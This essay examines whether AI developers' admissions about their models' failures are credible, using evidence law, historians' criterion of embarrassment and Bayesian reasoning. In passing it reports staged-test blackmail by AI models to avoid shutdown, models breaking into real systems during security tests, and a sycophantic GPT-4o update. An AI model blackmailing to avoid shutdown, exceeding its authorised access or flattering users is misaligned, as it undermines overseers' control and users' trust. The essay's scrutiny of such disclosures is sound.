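# Statements against interest as a credibility signal for AI developers' safety claims

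## What AI developers admit, and why an admission might be believed

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train large AI models and sell access to them. Several now publish disclosures, which are unflattering reports about their own models or conduct. For example, a developer may report that its model resorted to blackmail in a test or broke into a real computer system. Many readers trust a developer more for making disclosures. Their reasoning resembles an old rule of evidence, under which courts give extra weight to some statements because they damaged the person who made them. It is harder to say how well that reasoning works for a company describing its own models, but the question matters because outsiders have few other ways to learn about such problems.

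Developers hold the training data, the records of what their models did during testing, and some models that they never release. The public learned in August 2026 that Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than the best model the company offered to others (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Developers don't always publish even basic facts about the models they do release. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers each year on how much they publish. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), it gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

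Giving an outsider access narrows this gap but doesn't close it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access to Anthropic in October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Legislators have less access. When the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pressed Anthropic that year about break-ins by its models, the office had to base the arguments in its follow-up letter on the company's own written answers.

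Developers also earn more when people think their models are safe. A developer will therefore announce that the risk is low whether its models are safe, dangerous or unexamined, so readers learn very little from the announcement. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a message that anyone can send without losing anything, whether or not it is true. A false reassurance can prove expensive later if a leak or a lawsuit exposes it, so companies' safety claims perhaps fit this definition only approximately.

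An unfavourable statement seems easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent a story that harms it. When Anthropic reported bad behaviour by its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it met a backlash on social media. Some people pointed out that the results would make users distrust both the model and the company, as Goldman (2025) wrote in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. A company that made up such results would damage its reputation over a failure that never happened. The same reasoning applies to a statement against interest, which is a statement so damaging to its maker, when made, that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it true.

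Economists use the related term "costly signal" for an act that conveys information because a sender without the claimed quality would lose too much by doing it. A long warranty on a car is a standard example, since a firm that builds unreliable cars would lose a lot of money honouring it. A statement against interest gives us a reason to believe the thing admitted, whereas a costly signal gives us a reason to believe something about the sender, and only if the act would harm a bad sender more than a good one. A damaging admission can therefore be believable without being a costly signal, because a developer with a great deal to hide may still be able to withstand the harm from admitting one modest failure.

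### Five kinds of disclosure

Much of what developers admit concerns misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned when it acts, or is disposed to act, in ways that a reasonable person would object to and its developer did not want. Anthropic's formal definition, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), applies to individual computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it influences, or could plausibly influence, the model's output, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the company's written account of how its models should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic adds that misaligned computation need not be observable, so by this definition a developer could have a misaligned model and not know it.

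AI developers make five main kinds of disclosure, which differ in how voluntary they are and in who else might have known the facts.

Staged test results are the most familiar kind of admission. A staged test is an artificial scenario that researchers build to see whether a model will misbehave. Developers usually report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, behaviour and risks. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic wrote the scenario itself, and no real person was harmed.

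Some admissions concern incidents that affected real systems or people. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Someone outside the company was affected and might eventually report the incident.

Training mistakes are errors in how a developer made, checked or released a model. For example, OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 how an update had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The public may see the effects of such a mistake, but usually only staff know the cause.

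A company-wide risk report assesses the danger from all of a developer's models taken together, including ones it has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A report like this includes facts that are unfavorable to the developer, but its conclusion is largely favorable.

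Admissions in legal filings are the least voluntary. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must submit to the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

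Four of these five examples come from one company, and some developers publish far less. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM scored thirteen developers on transparency. IBM got 95 points out of 100, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before. Part of that fall must reflect the scoring, since the researchers changed their criteria and made several of them harder to meet, but some companies' scores fell much further than others. Stanford HAI, the centre's parent institute, reported that Meta had dropped from 60 to 31. It concluded that how much a company publishes depends mainly on how much that company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

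These scores measure openness in general, including openness about data and business practices, so a high score doesn't show that a company has admitted anything. Anthropic has a record of admissions, but it doesn't cooperate with every request. It did not prepare a transparency report for the 2025 index, so the Stanford team compiled one.

Developers differ in how much they publish about their own models, so the number of alarming findings each one reports does not show whose models behave better. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing its card, as Goldman noted. When Anthropic later ran its blackmail scenario on sixteen models from several developers, GPT-4.1 attempted blackmail in 80% of runs.

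### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Users complained, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

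OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had fallen short and listed remedies. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the follow-up, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The second post explained both the probable cause and the decision that let the update through.

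The cause lay in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a model more likely to write the kinds of responses that the developer's system scores highly. The score combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards agreeing. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

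More damaging, I think most readers would agree, was the story of the review.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. None of the tests that could hold back a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results, launched anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the results looked good.

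OpenAI's disclosure that it overrode doubts voiced by testers is the part of its account that comes closest to a statement against interest, because nobody outside the company could have discovered this the way any ChatGPT user could have discovered the flattery.

### Three things a reader might infer

A reader of OpenAI's account might conclude that the testers really had doubts, that OpenAI is honest, or that its models are safe. People easily move from one of these conclusions to another, but the account supports them to very different degrees.

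The safest inference is that the event or finding a developer discloses is real, in this case that OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' misgivings. The company was in a position to know, and the story embarrassed it. If it had invented the story, it would more likely have left the testers out.

Candour, a developer's general disposition to report damaging facts even when it could hide them, is harder to establish because one disclosure is only a small sample of the developer's behaviour. OpenAI published its full account after users had complained and after its first explanation had disappointed at least one expert reader. The account is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI will explain a failure everybody has noticed, but much weaker evidence that it would report one nobody had noticed. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained several admissions that the company had not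 been obliged to make. Mowshowitz counted the report as moderately good news, but said this presumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders have no direct way to check that.

The inference is weakest when it is extended to the developer's overall conclusion about risk, such as "the risk from this model is low", because that conclusion favours the developer. An admission gains credibility by going against the developer's interest, but a reassuring claim beside it does not, so a reader needs some other reason to believe that claim. The developer's candour would be one reason, but even perfect candour is not enough, because a sincere developer can be wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search of its records for break-ins by its models found three and missed a fourth. According to Nolan,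 Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company may become less able to measure how aligned its models are.

An admission can count against the overall safety claim. OpenAI's account is evidence that its tests missed a serious fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Readers who believe the account should trust those tests less, even if they admire the company for admitting this.

Outside review could in principle supply the missing support. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's claim about misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning far better than its facts.

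## What courts require before they trust a statement against interest

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. US federal courts normally exclude it because the speaker was not under oath, the jury could not watch the speaker's manner, and the other side could not cross-examine the speaker.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice O'Connor wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that the speaker of such a statement might be lying, might have misperceived the events or might remember them badly, and that a listener might misunderstand the words. The exception for statements against interest mainly guards against lying. Its drafting committee reasoned that people seldom say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". People may also check such facts more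 carefully than flattering ones, but someone who sincerely confesses to a mistake can still describe it wrongly.

### The elements of Rule 804(b)(3)

Federal courts apply the exception through Rule 804(b)(3), whose current text is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). A party offering a statement under this rule has to establish several things.

The speaker must be unavailable, which covers speakers who have died, are too ill to testify, cannot be brought to court by reasonable means, refuse to testify despite a court order, cannot remember the subject, or have a legal privilege not to answer. This condition has little to do with credibility. Courts would rather question a speaker in person than rely on a report of what the speaker once said. AI developers are seldom unavailable in this sense, since their staff could answer questions, but most readers cannot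 compel them to.

The statement must also threaten a particular kind of interest. It can run against the speaker's money or property, undermine the speaker's legal claim against someone else, or expose the speaker to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. The standard does not include shame or loss of reputation, so bad publicity for a company would matter only so far as it cost the company money or invited legal trouble. The harm must also be substantial enough to support the inference of sincerity, which means the statement has to be "so contrary" to the speaker's interest, or create "so great a tendency" towards liability, that it does so.

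Courts judge the harm as of when the speaker made the statement. Suppose a man says he owns a car, and learns a week later that bank robbers used it to escape. His words may now get him into serious trouble, but they were harmless when he spoke, so the trouble gives us no reason to think he was telling the truth. Conversely, a confession that was dangerous when made keeps its value even if the danger has since passed.

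Courts test sincerity by asking whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if they believed it to be true. A judge therefore doesn't have to find out what the speaker felt, which would be difficult when the speaker is dead or silent. Because the test concerns belief, a statement can pass it and still be false.

In a criminal case, a statement offered because it tends to expose the speaker to criminal liability must also be supported by corroborating circumstances that "clearly indicate its trustworthiness". Until 2010, the rule's text required this only for statements that helped the accused, such as another person's confession to the crime. It now also covers statements that the prosecution offers.

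Judges disagreed about what could count as corroboration. Most looked at independent evidence about whether the statement was true, but some considered only the circumstances in which the speaker had made it. An amendment in force since 1 December 2024 requires federal courts to consider both the totality of the circumstances and "any evidence that supports or undermines" the statement. The drafters' note to this change in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the example of a third person who confesses to a crime. The judge should ask when the person confessed, how spontaneously and with what motives, but must also consider other evidence for or against the confession, such as whether anything places that person near the scene. According to a committee packet from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), Colorado's state courts were still limited to "intrinsic factors" in December 2025, though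 the committee was considering a broader test.

The amendment matters beyond criminal law because it separates two reasons for believing an admission. One is that the speaker had no motive to invent it, and the other is that other evidence supports it. A reader who considers only motive is using the approach the federal rulemakers rejected.

### How the exception came to cover confessions of crime

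For a long time courts applied the exception only to statements that threatened the speaker's money or property. The leading English authority was *The Sussex Peerage Case* (1844). Augustus d'Este claimed the titles of his father, the Duke of Sussex, and had to prove that his parents had validly married. A clergyman, dead by the time of the hearing, had told his own son that he had performed the ceremony. The House of Lords refused to let the son repeat this in evidence, because the clergyman had risked no money by saying it, and the law did not recognise fear of prosecution as an interest.

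The U.S. Supreme Court followed that decision in *Donnelly v. United States* (1913). A jury had convicted Donnelly of murdering a man named Chickasaw on an Indian reservation in California. Donnelly offered evidence that another man, Joe Dick, had confessed to the killing shortly before dying. Some physical evidence supported the confession. Footprints led from the scene towards a camp where Dick was staying, and a mark beside them suggested that someone had sat down, perhaps short of breath. Dick had suffered from tuberculosis. The Court still held that the trial judge was right to exclude the confession. Justice Holmes, joined by two colleagues, wrote in dissent that "no other statement is so much against interest as a confession of murder".

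Holmes's point seems obviously right, but the judges who disagreed had reasons for caution. They thought people confess to crimes for many reasons unrelated to whether they committed them, which makes a confession less reliable than an acknowledgement of a debt. They also feared that friends of the accused would invent confessions and attribute them to people who were dead or missing.

*Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973) brought the results of this caution before the U.S. Supreme Court. Mississippi had prosecuted Leon Chambers for the murder of Aaron Liberty, a policeman shot during a disturbance in Woodville in June 1969. Before he died, Liberty fired into an alley and hit Chambers. Another man, Gable McDonald, had told three friends on separate occasions that he was the killer. He also gave Chambers's lawyers a sworn confession, which he withdrew a month later. The jury heard the sworn confession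 and the withdrawal, but it was not allowed to consider the friends' accounts because Mississippi still recognised only statements against financial interest.

The Supreme Court ruled that Chambers had not had a fair trial. It found four reasons to regard McDonald's remarks to his friends as reliable. He had made them spontaneously, to people he knew well, soon after the shooting. Other evidence supported them, including an eyewitness's testimony and McDonald's ownership of a revolver of the right calibre. The remarks brought him no benefit and could have led to his prosecution. And he was in the courtroom, so the state could have cross-examined him. Damage to the speaker was therefore one of four reasons, even in the case that did most to discredit the old restriction.

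The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, extended the exception to statements that expose the speaker to criminal liability and added a requirement of corroboration. The House committee that added the requirement said its standard would change the result in cases like Donnelly's, where independent evidence supported the dead man's confession.

### Williamson v. United States

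In *Williamson*, the Supreme Court considered a confession with both damaging and convenient remarks. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on a highway, searched his rental car with his consent, and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Several items in the car pointed to another man, Fredel Williamson, including luggage with his sister's initials and a rental agreement that listed him as an additional driver.

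Harris first told a federal drug agent, Donald Walton, that he had got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to Williamson, and that he was supposed to leave it in a dumpster that night. He repeated the story in person a few hours later. When Walton began arranging a delivery under police surveillance, Harris jumped up and said the story was untrue. He now said he had been driving the drugs to Atlanta for Williamson, who was travelling ahead in another rental car. Williamson, he said, had turned round and seen the police searching Harris's trunk. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson. He wouldn't let Walton record the interview and wouldn't sign a written statement.

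Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even after the prosecution gave him immunity and the judge held him in contempt, so he was unavailable as a witness. The judge let Walton tell the jury what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

All nine justices agreed to set aside the appeal court's judgment, but they disagreed about the rule. Six held that the exception admits only remarks that are individually damaging to the speaker, even if the confession as a whole is damaging. O'Connor gave a reason that applies well outside courtrooms: "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". A damaging truth can make the falsehood beside it more persuasive. Harris's first account was an example, since its harmless details, such as the dumpster, turned out to be false.

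Under the majority's approach, a remark can qualify without sounding like a confession if, read in context, it harms the person making it. An innocent-looking remark such as "Sam and I went to Joe's house" may be damaging if it links the speaker to a conspiracy between Sam and Joe. Justice Scalia imagined a robber who describes lawfully buying a gun and parking outside a bank, and then describes the robbery. A judge could admit the lawful details too, because they would help to convict the speaker.

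O'Connor thought some of Harris's remarks passed this test. By admitting he knew about the cocaine, he gave up his only possible defence. But his remarks about Williamson added little to his own criminal exposure and might have reduced it, because minor participants in a conspiracy often receive shorter sentences than its leaders, especially if they help to catch them. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to examine each remark separately.

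Justice Ginsburg, with three colleagues, would have gone further and excluded everything Harris had said. The police had caught him with enough cocaine to bring a minimum sentence of 12 years, even for a first offence. Denying knowledge of it would probably not have saved him, so admitting it did him very little additional harm, and he used the admission to present Williamson as the "big fish". Her argument is useful for judging any admission made after discovery. The admitted facts may be very damaging, but the speaker already faces their consequences, so the relevant harm is only what the admission adds.

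Justice Kennedy, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Thomas, disagreed with the majority about whether to admit the remarks surrounding a statement against interest, a question that had long divided legal scholars. John Henry Wigmore would have accepted every fact in the statement because the speaker was being sincere. Charles McCormick would have accepted neutral remarks and excluded self-serving ones. A third scholar, Jefferson, would have accepted only the damaging fact. Kennedy thought the majority had adopted this narrowest position without good authority. The rule's text did not address the question, but the drafters' note referred to admitting "related statements" and cited McCormick. He also worried that under the majority's rule the exception could almost never be used against an accused person, since the words that incriminate a speaker seldom incriminate anyone else.

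The majority's approach can also hurt defendants. Kennedy gave the example of a man who says "I robbed the store alone". On Kennedy's reading of the decision, someone else on trial for that robbery could introduce only the words "I robbed the store", without the word "alone" that would clear them. People usually convey facts in connected accounts, so taking statements apart can remove context that is both true and important.

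Kennedy would have admitted remarks related to a damaging one, with two exceptions. He would have excluded a related remark that was so self-serving as to be unreliable, such as one shifting the blame for a killing to an accomplice. He would have excluded the entire statement, even the damaging parts, if the speaker probably had a significant motive to win favourable treatment, as when the government had offered leniency for a confession.

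The dispute was therefore about neutral remarks. None of the opinions would treat a self-serving claim as more credible because it appears next to an admission, which matters for the reassurances that developers attach to their risk reports.

### When a party's own words count against it

Lawyers also use the word "admission" for a statement by one party that the opposing party introduces in court, even if the statement wasn't damaging when made. Under Rule 801(d)(2), the federal rules don't class such a statement as hearsay, and the speaker need not be unavailable. The rule also covers statements by a party's employees on matters within their jobs. For example, a customer who sues a company over a faulty product can introduce an old advertisement in which the company called the product perfectly safe.

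The rule rests on fairness between opponents. A party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can come to court and explain what it meant. Only a party's opponent can use the rule to introduce that party's statements, so the company could not use it to introduce its own advertisement as proof that the product was safe.

A developer's statement doesn't gain the credibility of a statement against interest merely because a plaintiff's lawyer quotes it in a lawsuit. The judge may have admitted it without considering whether it was likely to be true. Many corporate documents that sound like confessions when a lawyer reads them aloud were routine, or even boastful, when someone wrote them.

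### People who falsely harm themselves

The exception depends on the premise that people rarely tell lies that harm themselves. DNA evidence has severely tested that premise by proving the innocence of people who had confessed to serious crimes. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has documented 455 cases in the United States in which DNA testing cleared a convicted person, and more than 100 of them involved a false confession. The Innocence Project's earlier count, *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989–2020)*, put the share at 29%, and 49% of those who had falsely confessed were 21 or younger when arrested. The share is lower when exonerations without DNA evidence are included. MSUToday (2025), citing the National Registry of Exonerations, reported that false confessions played a part in 15% of exonerations in 2024.

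These numbers show that some people do falsely confess to grave crimes. They can't be used to estimate how often confessions are false, because a list of exonerations contains only cases that went badly wrong. Adams (2026), in *Recalibrating the risk of false confession wrongful convictions*, criticises research that relies on such lists while ignoring the far larger number of interrogations that produced no false confession. The premise could hold for the great majority of confessions even though it failed in hundreds of known cases.

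According to the Wilson Center, nearly all of the false confessions in its database included facts that, prosecutors argued, only the real criminal could have known. Since the people who confessed were innocent, they must have learned those facts some other way, most likely from the police who questioned them. Researchers call this contamination. A detailed confession can therefore appear well corroborated when the details and the corroboration both come from the same investigators, so real support has to come from a source independent of them.

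A confession can also discourage people from looking for that support. The Death Penalty Information Center's *False and Contaminated Confessions Prevalent in Death Row Exonerations* (2025) describes the case of Damon Thibodeaux, who falsely confessed after nine hours of interrogation. After he confessed, the police did not carry out the DNA tests that would have proved him innocent.

Kassin and Cleary (2025) reviewed psychological research on the interrogation tactics that lead innocent people to confess and on the kinds of people who are most vulnerable to them. Innocent people confess partly because their short-term and long-term interests can conflict. An exhausted suspect wants the questioning to stop, and confessing stops it tonight. The confession does lasting harm, but the trial is months away and the suspect may hope to set things right before then.

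McDonald's sworn confession in *Chambers* may have had the same structure. When he withdrew it, he said an acquaintance had promised him that he would not go to jail and would receive part of the money from a lawsuit against the town. If that was true, he expected to profit from confessing to murder. His casual remarks to friends brought no such reward, which makes them better evidence than the sworn confession, even though the confession appeared more solemn and damaging.

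Loyalty can also motivate a false confession. In an earlier Mississippi case, a man reportedly confessed to a murder with which the state had charged his brother. The court suspected that he confessed to free his brother, knowing that he would probably never suffer for it because he had fled.

Most of this applies poorly to AI developers. A company that publishes a report about its models has lawyers, time to prepare and no interrogator, so it is much less likely than a frightened teenager to invent a failure. The need to look for a more immediate benefit still applies, however. A company may accept some lasting damage to its reputation in return for something it wants now, such as an end to a bad news story or credit with a regulator for cooperating. That would usually affect which facts it chose and how it described them more than whether they were true.

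### The criterion of embarrassment

Historians who study the life of Jesus make a similar inference, which they call the criterion of embarrassment. If a story would have embarrassed the early Christians who wrote it down, they probably didn't make it up. A standard example is the baptism of Jesus by John the Baptist. John baptised people as a sign of repentance for their sins, so the event might suggest that Jesus had sins to repent of, or that John was his superior. The Gospel of Mark describes the baptism without addressing this problem. In Matthew's version, John objects that Jesus ought to be baptising him, and many historians think this was added to explain an awkward fact that was too well known to leave out.

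If the baptism was too well known to omit, the writers' mention of it is good evidence that it happened but weak evidence that they were candid. The same is true when a company admits something its customers have already noticed.

The main criticism of the criterion is that we may misjudge what embarrassed the author. In Mark, Jesus cries out on the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?" The words open Psalm 22, a lament that ends in praise of God, and early Christians may have valued the cry because it connected his death with scripture. To a modern reader, though, it can sound like a loss of faith that no follower would invent. Guesses about what embarrassed these authors are hard to check, because historians know their feelings mostly from the same few texts whose reliability is in question.

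A related objection is that authors choose what to include. A writer could have left out a story that was purely embarrassing and known to few people. Its inclusion suggests that it served some purpose for the writer, even if we can't see what. This objection applies with some force to companies' voluntary disclosures, since the companies could also have stayed silent.

Courts are less exposed to this problem because a judge usually knows what the speaker had to fear. Justice Ginsburg, for example, could look up the minimum sentence for 19 kilograms of cocaine. Outsiders can't look up what an AI developer has to fear, so they have to guess whether its leaders regard an alarming test result as a humiliation, a routine finding or evidence of thorough testing.

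### Five questions for a developer's statement

The legal conditions and the historians' difficulties suggest five questions to ask about anything unflattering that a developer publishes. No court applies them as a set. Most of the answers will be matters of degree, so it helps to use them to calculate how far an admission should shift a reader's belief.

1. Was the statement damaging when the developer made it? A reader should consider what the company knew and stood to lose on the day of publication. If a research paper attracted praise when it came out and caused a scandal two years later, the scandal adds nothing to the paper's credibility.

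2. Was it damaging in the developer's own eyes? A result that horrifies a newspaper reader may strike a safety researcher as good work. Signs that a company resisted publishing something, or first released a vaguer version, are better evidence of its discomfort than the reader's own reaction.

3. Was it damaging enough to matter? The harm should be large compared with what the company gained by speaking, and only the harm that the statement added should count. Harris lost little by admitting to drugs that the police had already found.

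4. Was this particular sentence damaging? In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the sentence reporting that the company had overridden its testers' doubts hurt it. The promise to give such doubts more weight in future did not.

5. Does anything corroborate it? The best support comes from people who learned the facts independently, such as the owner of a computer system that a model broke into. A coherent account is not enough, since the false confessions were coherent too. The reader should also look for evidence that the admission is wrong, including evidence that the real failure was worse than the one the developer described.

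## How much an admission should change what we believe

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule then takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

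The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 should leave the belief unchanged, however dramatic the evidence looks. The figures in the following examples are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real developers.

### Is the reported behaviour serious?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some behaviour of a new model is a serious problem, and the developer then publishes an alarming report about it. The reader judges that the developer would publish such a report 80% of the time if the behaviour was a serious problem and 5% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. Multiplying the reader's original odds of 1:4 by 16 gives 16:4, so the reader should be 80% confident that the behaviour is a serious problem.

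Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such behaviours, 20 are serious and lead to 16 alarming reports, while the other 80 lead to 4. So 16 of the 20 alarming reports concern something serious.

Now suppose that a developer benefits from raising alarm, perhaps because it brings press coverage or makes the model seem powerful, and so publishes alarming reports on 40% of harmless behaviours. The 80 harmless behaviours then lead to 32 reports instead of 4. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the reader's confidence rises only to 33%.

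The report might be word-for-word identical in both situations. Studying it more closely won't help much, because the situations differ in how likely the developer would have been to publish it if nothing serious had been wrong. Readers tend to neglect this probability, although small errors in it matter a good deal. If the reader in the first example had put it at 10% instead of 5%, confidence would have reached only 67% instead of 80%. Raising the other probability from 80% to 100% would have increased confidence from 80% to just 83%.

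An admission is better evidence that a behaviour happened than that it is serious. A company that profits from alarm has a reason to exaggerate a true result, but much less reason to invent one, since its own staff would know and outsiders might try to repeat the test. A reader can be almost sure that a model wrote a blackmail message in a staged test and still doubt that the result means much outside the test.

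The same arithmetic explains why a biased source can be worth hearing. Calvert analysed this in a 1985 model of political advice, in which a rational decision maker consults imperfect advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

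Suppose a neutral adviser warns of danger 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. A second adviser, who badly wants the project to go ahead, warns 30% of the time when the danger is real and 2% of the time when it isn't. If a leader initially puts the chance of danger at 20%, the neutral adviser's warning raises that estimate to 50%, while the enthusiast's raises it to 79%. But the enthusiast's reassurance is weaker evidence. It lowers the estimate only to 15%, while the neutral adviser's lowers it to about 6%.

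An AI developer resembles the enthusiast if it mainly wants people to think its models are safe. Its warnings then deserve a lot of weight and its reassurances very little. But a developer may also want people to think its models are powerful, and a warning can help persuade them. Calvert's argument assumes that the listener knows which way the adviser is biased, so a source with two opposing motives is harder to interpret than one with a single strong and obvious motive.

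### Is the developer candid?

Judging the developer's candour requires a separate calculation, because it rests on different evidence, namely that the developer chose to disclose a damaging fact it knew about.

Suppose some developers are candid and the rest are strategic, reporting damaging facts only when that serves their interests. Real companies mix the two, and people inside them disagree, but the simplification makes the inference easier to follow. Suppose also that the reader initially thinks a developer is 50% likely to be candid, and expects candid developers to disclose damaging facts 90% of the time. The figure is below 100% because they sometimes overlook a problem's importance or have a legal reason to wait.

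| How often strategic developers disclose | Likelihood ratio of a disclosure | Belief in candour after a disclosure | Belief in candour after learning that the developer hid the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A single disclosure is strong evidence of candour if strategic developers rarely disclose, but it is no evidence of candour if they disclose as often as candid developers do.

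Readers see every disclosure, but they learn of a concealment only if somebody exposes it. If they give a company credit for each admission and never allow for facts that may still be hidden, they will come to trust almost any company that publishes regularly.

Several disclosures can add up to good evidence even when each is weak. If strategic developers disclose 70% of the time, it would take nine disclosures to raise a reader's belief from 50% to about 90%. This assumes the disclosures are independent, which they may well not be. If a company has decided that a reputation for openness helps it recruit researchers, that decision could explain all nine, and together they would be little better evidence than one.

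### When a strategic developer discloses

How often a strategic developer discloses depends on what it expects to lose either way. Four quantities enter the decision:

- C is the harm to the developer from the facts becoming public.
- G is what it gains by disclosing them itself, such as credit for openness or the chance to tell the story first.
- q is the detection probability, as the developer estimates it.
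- L is the extra loss if someone exposes the concealment, such as a fine or a collapse of trust.

A developer that discloses suffers C but gains G, so its net cost is C − G. A developer that conceals loses nothing if the facts stay hidden. If they come out, which happens with probability q, it loses C + L. Its expected loss from concealing is therefore q × (C + L), and it discloses when

C − G < q × (C + L)

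The following cases all set C at 10 and L at 20.

| Situation | G | q | Net cost of disclosing | Expected loss from concealing | Strategic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, exposure unlikely | 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 3 | Conceal |
| Large gain, exposure unlikely | 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | Disclose |
| Small gain, exposure likely | 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 12 | Disclose |

When the gain from openness is large, the developer discloses because that gain offsets most of the damage. It also discloses when exposure is likely, because it expects a greater loss if it waits. In that case it would disclose even if openness brought no gain, since a certain loss of 10 is better than an expected loss of 12.

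A strategic developer would disclose a problem if it had much to gain from doing so or expected the problem to be exposed anyway. A candid developer would probably disclose in these situations too, so the disclosure is very weak evidence of which kind of developer made it. A reader who thought the developer was about 50% likely to be candid should stay near that estimate. A disclosure helps distinguish the two kinds only when the gain is small and exposure is unlikely, because a strategic developer would then have kept quiet.

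The harm an admission does to the developer is a poor measure of how much it should change our beliefs. Disclosure harms the developer by 8 units whether exposure is likely or unlikely, and only the consequences of silence differ. Justice Ginsburg made the same point about Harris, the driver in *Williamson*, whose probability of exposure, q, was 1 once the police had found the cocaine.

Under this condition, a strategic developer with G at 2, q at 0.1 and L at 20 discloses facts that would do less than about 4.4 units of harm and hides anything worse. It could therefore build a long and entirely accurate record of admitting modest failures. The pattern weakens if worse facts are more likely to leak, or if hiding them brings a heavier penalty. For example, if L is always twice C, any detection probability above one third makes disclosure the better choice no matter how bad the facts are.

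Outsiders seldom know any of these numbers. But a reader can roughly estimate the chance that disclosure was in the developer's interest, and use that as the probability that a strategic developer would disclose. If the estimate is 70%, belief in the developer's candour should rise from 50% to 56%.

The timing of an admission can improve the estimate. A developer's estimate of q may rise sharply when a journalist calls or an employee resigns in anger, so an admission published the day after such an event deserves less credit than the same admission published a month before it. A developer also acts on its own guess about detection, so it will hide things that later come out if it is too confident of its secrecy, and admit things nobody would have found if it is too nervous.

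When a developer admits a problem that others would probably have exposed anyway, the admission is weaker evidence of the developer's candour. But it is stronger evidence that the reported fact is true, because the people who could have exposed a concealment could also expose a false account.

### Why a cost that everyone pays separates nobody

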